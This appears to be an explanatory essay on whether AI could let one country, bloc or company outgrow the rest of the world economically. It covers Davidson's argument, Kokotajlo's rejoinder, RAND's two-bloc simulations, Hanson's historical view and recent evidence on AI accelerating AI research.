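| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, in which Germany led | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, and widespread training in mechanical engineering | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips, in which Japan did very well | Computers in every industry, and many more trained programmers | United States |

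The last case is the most useful for thinking about AI. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it was winning in the most advanced industries. Japan never did, and the computer boom after 1995 was mainly American.

Other evidence fits parts of the thesis. Kelly and colleagues found that English industry grew where mechanical skill was plentiful. Comin and Mestieri found that, worldwide, how much a country used a technology came to matter more than when it arrived. Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it, so rankings based on patents and research papers overrate it. But China's factories install more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, which is a strong counterexample.

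Ding's three cases could have other explanations. The United States had a huge domestic market and abundant resources in 1900, and would probably have overtaken Britain even with worse engineering schools. Japan's growth slowed after a property and stock market crash that had little to do with how many programmers it trained. It is also hard to separate the effects of inventing a technology from those of spreading it, because Britain led in both during the first period and the United States led in both with computers. Only the middle case clearly shows a country overtaking the pioneer. The cases also compare rich countries that could all afford the machines, so they are of limited use for predicting what would happen in a poor country like Mali.

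People who expect AI to speed up AI research doubt the whole comparison with earlier technologies, because electric motors did not help design much better motors within months.

Ownership is another difference. A factory that bought an electric motor paid once and kept the later gains, while a company that rents AI pays for every task. If the AI adds $100 to the company's output and the fee is $60, the user's country keeps $40 and the supplier's country earns up to $60, regardless of which country is better at spreading the technology. Competition from open-weight models pushes the fee down towards the cost of the computing, and Ding's argument then applies much as it did to motors. Without that competition, the inventor's country would collect a share of what every other country gains from using AI.

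## Whether one state could outgrow the rest of the world

Fees from foreign users of AI could make the leading country much richer, and some researchers think its lead could keep growing until it produced nearly all of the world's output. In that case, other countries might still gain something from AI, but nearly all the added income and power would belong to one state, so the change would be confined to that state.

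In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for "complete world domination". The obvious way to get one is military force. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson described how a country could instead become dominant peacefully, without breaking any international norm, if it grew faster than everyone else for long enough.

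### Why the largest economy might pull away

Davidson's argument has four premises:

1. AI and robots will eventually do nearly all mental and physical work.
2. An economy can then turn extra output into extra workers, who produce more output, so growth keeps speeding up as the economy gets larger.
3. If two separate economies follow the same path, the larger one therefore grows faster.
4. The larger economy's lead widens until it produces almost everything.

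Larger economies do not grow faster today. Output has doubled roughly every 30 years in large and small countries alike, so an economy eight times the size of another tends to stay eight times as large. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much, and if they are right, the second premise is false.

Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with the equation

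Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The starting growth rate is k × Y0, so an economy with 50 percent more output grows 50 percent faster. Suppose one bloc has 60 percent of world output and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and grows by 2 percent. They don't trade or copy each other's technology.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Its growth per year | Smaller bloc's output | Its growth per year | Larger bloc's share |
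|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

For the first 20 years the larger bloc gains only 9 points of world output. It gains 29 points in the next 13 years.

The equation can't hold literally, because it gives the larger bloc infinite output four months after year 33. Something would slow growth before then, and the outcome depends on what. If growth can't exceed 30 percent a year, the smaller bloc reaches that rate only in about year 47. By then the larger bloc produces about 99 percent of world output, and it keeps that share. But if the limit is on output, for example because usable energy runs out, the larger bloc reaches the limit first and the smaller one eventually catches up.

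### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with each other grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

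Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would reach 73 percent. The comparison favors Davidson's conclusion, because Britain started with a tiny share and even at its peak made less than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods.

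A group of countries could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a single state could. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could in theory do this without any one of them dominating the group.

The leader would also have to manage without some foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and replacing a company like ASML would take years. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could outgrow the rest. It could also threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its lead, or reduce its dependence gradually.

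How much the break would hurt depends on how fast the economy is already growing. If output falls to one third of its previous level, recovery takes about 19 months when output doubles every year, but 37 years at 3 percent growth. No government would choose a 37-year recovery, so the plan makes sense only after growth has become explosive.

The losses might also be unequal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, and the other countries lost only half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output. A leader that depended heavily on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories could lose its advantage by cutting itself off.

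### Copying, and the effort needed to stop it

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other states can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or learn from what the leader publishes. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades this way.

To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country's government would have to stop its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. This would reduce the country's output in the short run, and the companies would resist it. The country would also have to keep foreign spies and hackers from stealing its technology. If the leader were the United States, many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies just to dominate them.

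Davidson describes two situations in which a state might make the effort anyway. In the first, a small group could seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and block any trade that helped rivals. In the second, the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian states by extending their existing export controls. Davidson thinks the second is more likely, and that a bloc led by China could do the same if China led in AI.

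The members of such a bloc would have reason to worry about being excluded in turn. Suppose 100 people each control one percent of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent any part of the country from breaking away.

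Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying, and that it is unclear whether any country would make that effort.

The argument also sets aside war. A country that was about to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and power. The American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to Russia.

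### Whether copying would keep up with AI researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Davidson that copying might become too slow to matter. People work at human speed when they take apart a rival's product and figure out how to make it. If AI does the leader's research at 100 times that speed, a lead of six months equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Leaks would also become rarer, because few people would know the important secrets and AI systems don't leave for a competitor.

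Davidson answered that followers will have AI too. Copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI should speed it up at least as much. Both positions fit a simple rule:

progress the leader makes during copying = time people would need to copy × (leader's research speed ÷ follower's copying speed)

Suppose engineers without AI need a year to copy a product. In that year, a leader whose AI does research at 100 times human speed makes 100 years of ordinary progress. If the follower has AI that copies at 20 times human speed, the leader makes only 5 years of progress before the copy is finished. If both sides have equally fast AI, the leader makes one year of progress, as it would today.

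Davidson and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mostly about how good the followers' AI would be during the critical months. Davidson expects rapid progress in software to eventually slow, which would let others catch up in AI. By then the leader would need to own more than half of the world's useful machinery, and factories take time to build. A company such as ASML could also refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could find ways round such companies, and expects factory-building to speed up sooner than Davidson does.

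### Resources in space and the case of a single company

Davidson also argues that one country could gain far more energy than all the others combined by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the country would need to capture most of the remainder. Its economy wouldn't have to keep growing faster than the rest.

A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the resources in space, because other countries would race to claim their share. In that case, expanding into space wouldn't increase its lead, but it could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90 percent of world output when the expansion began and claimed 90 percent of the solar system, others could later copy all its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. A country with a modest lead could gain near-total control only if the first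 to arrive could keep everyone else out, and Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. A company could refuse sales that helped its rivals more easily than a country could. But the world's productive buildings and machines are worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with sole access to the best AI bought $1 trillion of machinery and kept its monopoly for another nine months. To overtake everyone else, it would have to double its machinery every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its machinery doubled once a year, as Davidson estimates it would just after AI matches people, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks the company would probably fail, but later gave it better odds because AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began.

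### RAND's model of two competing blocs

In Davidson's equation, a lead can come only from size. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models several sources of a lead and allows leads to fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot catch up. This can happen without the leader intending it or using force.

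The model has a leader and a follower, and it tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so zero means that the blocs are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change each year roughly as follows:

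change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

change in hardware gap = m × income gap + e × hardware gap

If a is negative, technology leads fade as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, a lead halves about every five years. If a is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI, so the lead grows. The number b measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Higher income pays for more data centres, at a rate given by m. Deployment and hardware leads fade at rates set by d and e, which are always negative in the simulations. A bloc can't deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

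While hardware is plentiful, leads fade only if both of these conditions hold:

a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and every lead shrinks. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and every lead grows, even though technology still leaks to the follower. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, in which the leader uses its AI more, learns from using it and improves it faster than the follower can copy.

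When a is positive, a × d is negative, so the second condition fails whatever the values of b and c, and any lead grows.

A shortage of hardware can slow this process without stopping it. The leader's income pays for data centres, the data centres allow wider use, and wider use improves its AI and raises its income again. If investment responds quickly, leads grow in this way when

b × m > a × (e + m)

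With a and e at −0.2, b at 0.9 and m at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap widens. That value of m means spending about 10 percent of GDP a year on AI hardware, which is comparable to mobilising for a war. At the bottom of Sytsma's range, this spending is 0.3 percent of GDP.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years.

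| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The leader's advantage fades | 21% |
| The advantage grows, but income stays below 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader reaches 100 times the follower's income | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, so a gap in the model can be growing without yet being large. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had AI that improved itself (a was positive), and these took about 10 years on average to reach that gap. Nearly all of the other 82 runs depended on reinvestment in hardware, and only two on the development flywheel alone.

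A longer head start made the gaps larger but had little effect on whether they grew. When investment responded quickly, 46 percent of runs with a 3-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62 percent of those with a 24-month head start. The share of runs in which the advantage faded stayed close to 20 percent.

Income here means output per person, so a hundredfold gap doesn't by itself mean that a country has outgrown the world. A country with 4 percent of the world's people and 100 times everyone else's income would produce about 81 percent of world output. To go from equality to that gap in 20 years, its income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's.

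Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more hardware. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it. Acting earlier raised the success rate in the runs with self-improving AI to about 25 percent. A follower can impose such restrictions only if it controls something the leader needs, which might be true of the Netherlands but would not be true of Malawi.

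### Why half of the runs is not a 50 percent chance

Sytsma presents the results as an exploration of the model and warns against reading them as forecasts. The results depend heavily on the range assumed for a, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is positive, so this assumption alone made technology leads self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs.

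Historical evidence supports the lower end of the range, since research has tended to lose its value at about 15 percent a year. The upper end comes from a chain of assumptions. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Multiplying gives

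0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The share that stays with the leader is exactly what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about, and Sytsma assumed it for simplicity.

The published counts can be used to estimate how the result would change with a different range. About 78 percent of the runs in which a was positive reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest.

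| Chance that technology leads feed on themselves | Resulting chance of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 0% | 5% |

Someone who thinks self-sustaining leads are unlikely can therefore accept the whole model and still doubt that a hundredfold gap will occur. Even the bottom row depends on wide ranges for b and c, which run from 0 to 1 and have no historical evidence behind them. Their product averages 0.25, while a × d can be at most 0.11 when a is negative. Leads therefore grow in most of the sampled cases where hardware is plentiful, even without self-improving AI.

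The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, which it isn't yet, and it doesn't explicitly include trade in goods or services. It lets gaps grow without limit, but Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, the gap could instead become very large but stable. The model shows which conditions would make a lead last, and that self-improving AI isn't strictly necessary, but it can't show how likely those conditions are.

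### Hanson's case that growth spurts are shared

The economist Robin Hanson looked at past accelerations in growth instead of modelling the next one. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 essay, Hanson counted four: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. First movers gained an advantage each time, but the advantage seems to have shrunk with each transition. Hanson suggested three reasons:

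- **Fewer generations:** the economy now doubles within fewer human generations, so a first mover's descendants have less time to displace everyone else before others catch up.
- **Better sharing of information:** the first animals with a useful gene could spread it only by having more offspring than their rivals. People can learn a useful technique from a neighbour.
- **More dependence on others:** it is harder for a group to displace others that it trades with. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained much more relative to outsiders.

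Hanson expected the next spurt to be enormous, with a doubling time between a week and a month, but predicted only moderate inequality. In his view, very large change can also be widely shared.

The history of industry partly supports Hanson. His account explains why Germany shared in the gains, but it is less reassuring for a country like India, which traded with Britain and still lost much of its industry.

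AI could also reverse the trend towards sharing information. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell only its answers, whereas a farmer couldn't hide a new crop from the neighbours. Open-weight models and published research have helped spread information about AI so far, but companies and governments can stop both. Four transitions are also a small sample, and three happened before people kept records.

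In 2011, Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Hanson argued that they would not, and thought it quite unlikely that one AI team could go from tiny to taking over the world within weeks. His objection is weaker against Davidson's scenario, in which the leader already has a large part of the world economy and takes years to pull away.

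### Factories, workers and materials abroad

A country that led in AI would have plenty of mental work to offer, but it would still need factories, manual workers and raw materials to put that work to use. Most of the world's supply of these is outside the United States. Even if American companies had by far the best AI, Davidson expects most of the manufacturing that uses it to happen in other countries.

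For example, an American AI system might show workers at a German factory how to make better robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American AI companies competed for the German business, German firms might keep most of the gains. If there were only one AI company, it could charge much more. If the US government banned American companies from selling such AI abroad, they would lose a large part of their revenue and might lose the market to Chinese companies.

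The leader could still earn more than half of the world's income if it collected enough in fees. Suppose the United States starts with 26 percent of world output and AI multiplies output by the same factor everywhere. American companies then receive a fraction f of the extra output abroad:

US share of world income = (0.26 × growth factor + f × 0.74 × (growth factor − 1)) ÷ growth factor

If output doubles, the United States would earn more than half of world income only if f, the share of other countries' gains that goes to it, were above about 65 percent. If output rises tenfold, the threshold falls to 36 percent. Even 36 percent would be hard to sustain with several competing suppliers, though it might not be with only one.

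If China led in AI, it could use more of the technology in its own factories than another leading state could, because it installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It would still need foreign materials and customers.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most important feedback in RAND's simulations is AI helping to build better AI. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far this has gone at one leading company, Anthropic. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the rate was as low as 1.3 times the earlier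 one or as high as 3 times.

METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration to AI, but was much less sure of the cause than of the acceleration itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, so outsiders can't check all of it.

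Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had just told investors it might "imminently" reach this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

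Doubling overall progress requires more than doubling the productivity of research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that progress also depends on compute and data, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. Suppose that progress rises with the square root of research work when compute stays fixed. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling, it has multiplied progress by 1.8, so it must have made research work about 3.2 times as productive (1.8²). The square root is only an illustration, but any rule with diminishing returns gives a figure above 1.8. A company that made its researchers faster without adding chips would therefore see a smaller increase in its overall progress.

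Public evidence from a few months earlier is weaker. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR study from August, found no appreciable acceleration in publicly recorded improvements to the efficiency of algorithms. METR found this puzzling because in January researchers had used a simple AI method to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, or AI may help most with problems that make up a small part of the field.

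Naam (2026) is also sceptical of self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. AISI thinks progress could slow down or speed up.

The evidence from Anthropic makes it more plausible that *a* is positive, but doesn't establish it. For *a* to be positive, the leader's AI would have to speed up the leader's research by more than the followers' AI speeds up theirs, and by enough to outweigh copying. If every developer's research doubled in speed, the gaps between them wouldn't necessarily widen.

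### Whether leads are widening

No laboratory has a clear and growing lead. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its index of general ability, with a score of 166, but Anthropic's best model was ahead in software engineering.

The lag between open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones has grown slightly on Epoch AI's measure of general ability but shrunk on AISI's hacking tasks. Both measures compare open and closed models rather than countries, so they are only a rough guide to the American lead over China.

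If the best models now improve faster than they used to, followers that stay equally far behind in ability should trail by fewer months. The lag in months has not clearly shrunk, which is slight evidence that the gap in ability is widening, although the error in these estimates is large enough to explain this. The estimates also cover only released models, and a company using AI to pull ahead in research would see the benefit first in its unreleased models.
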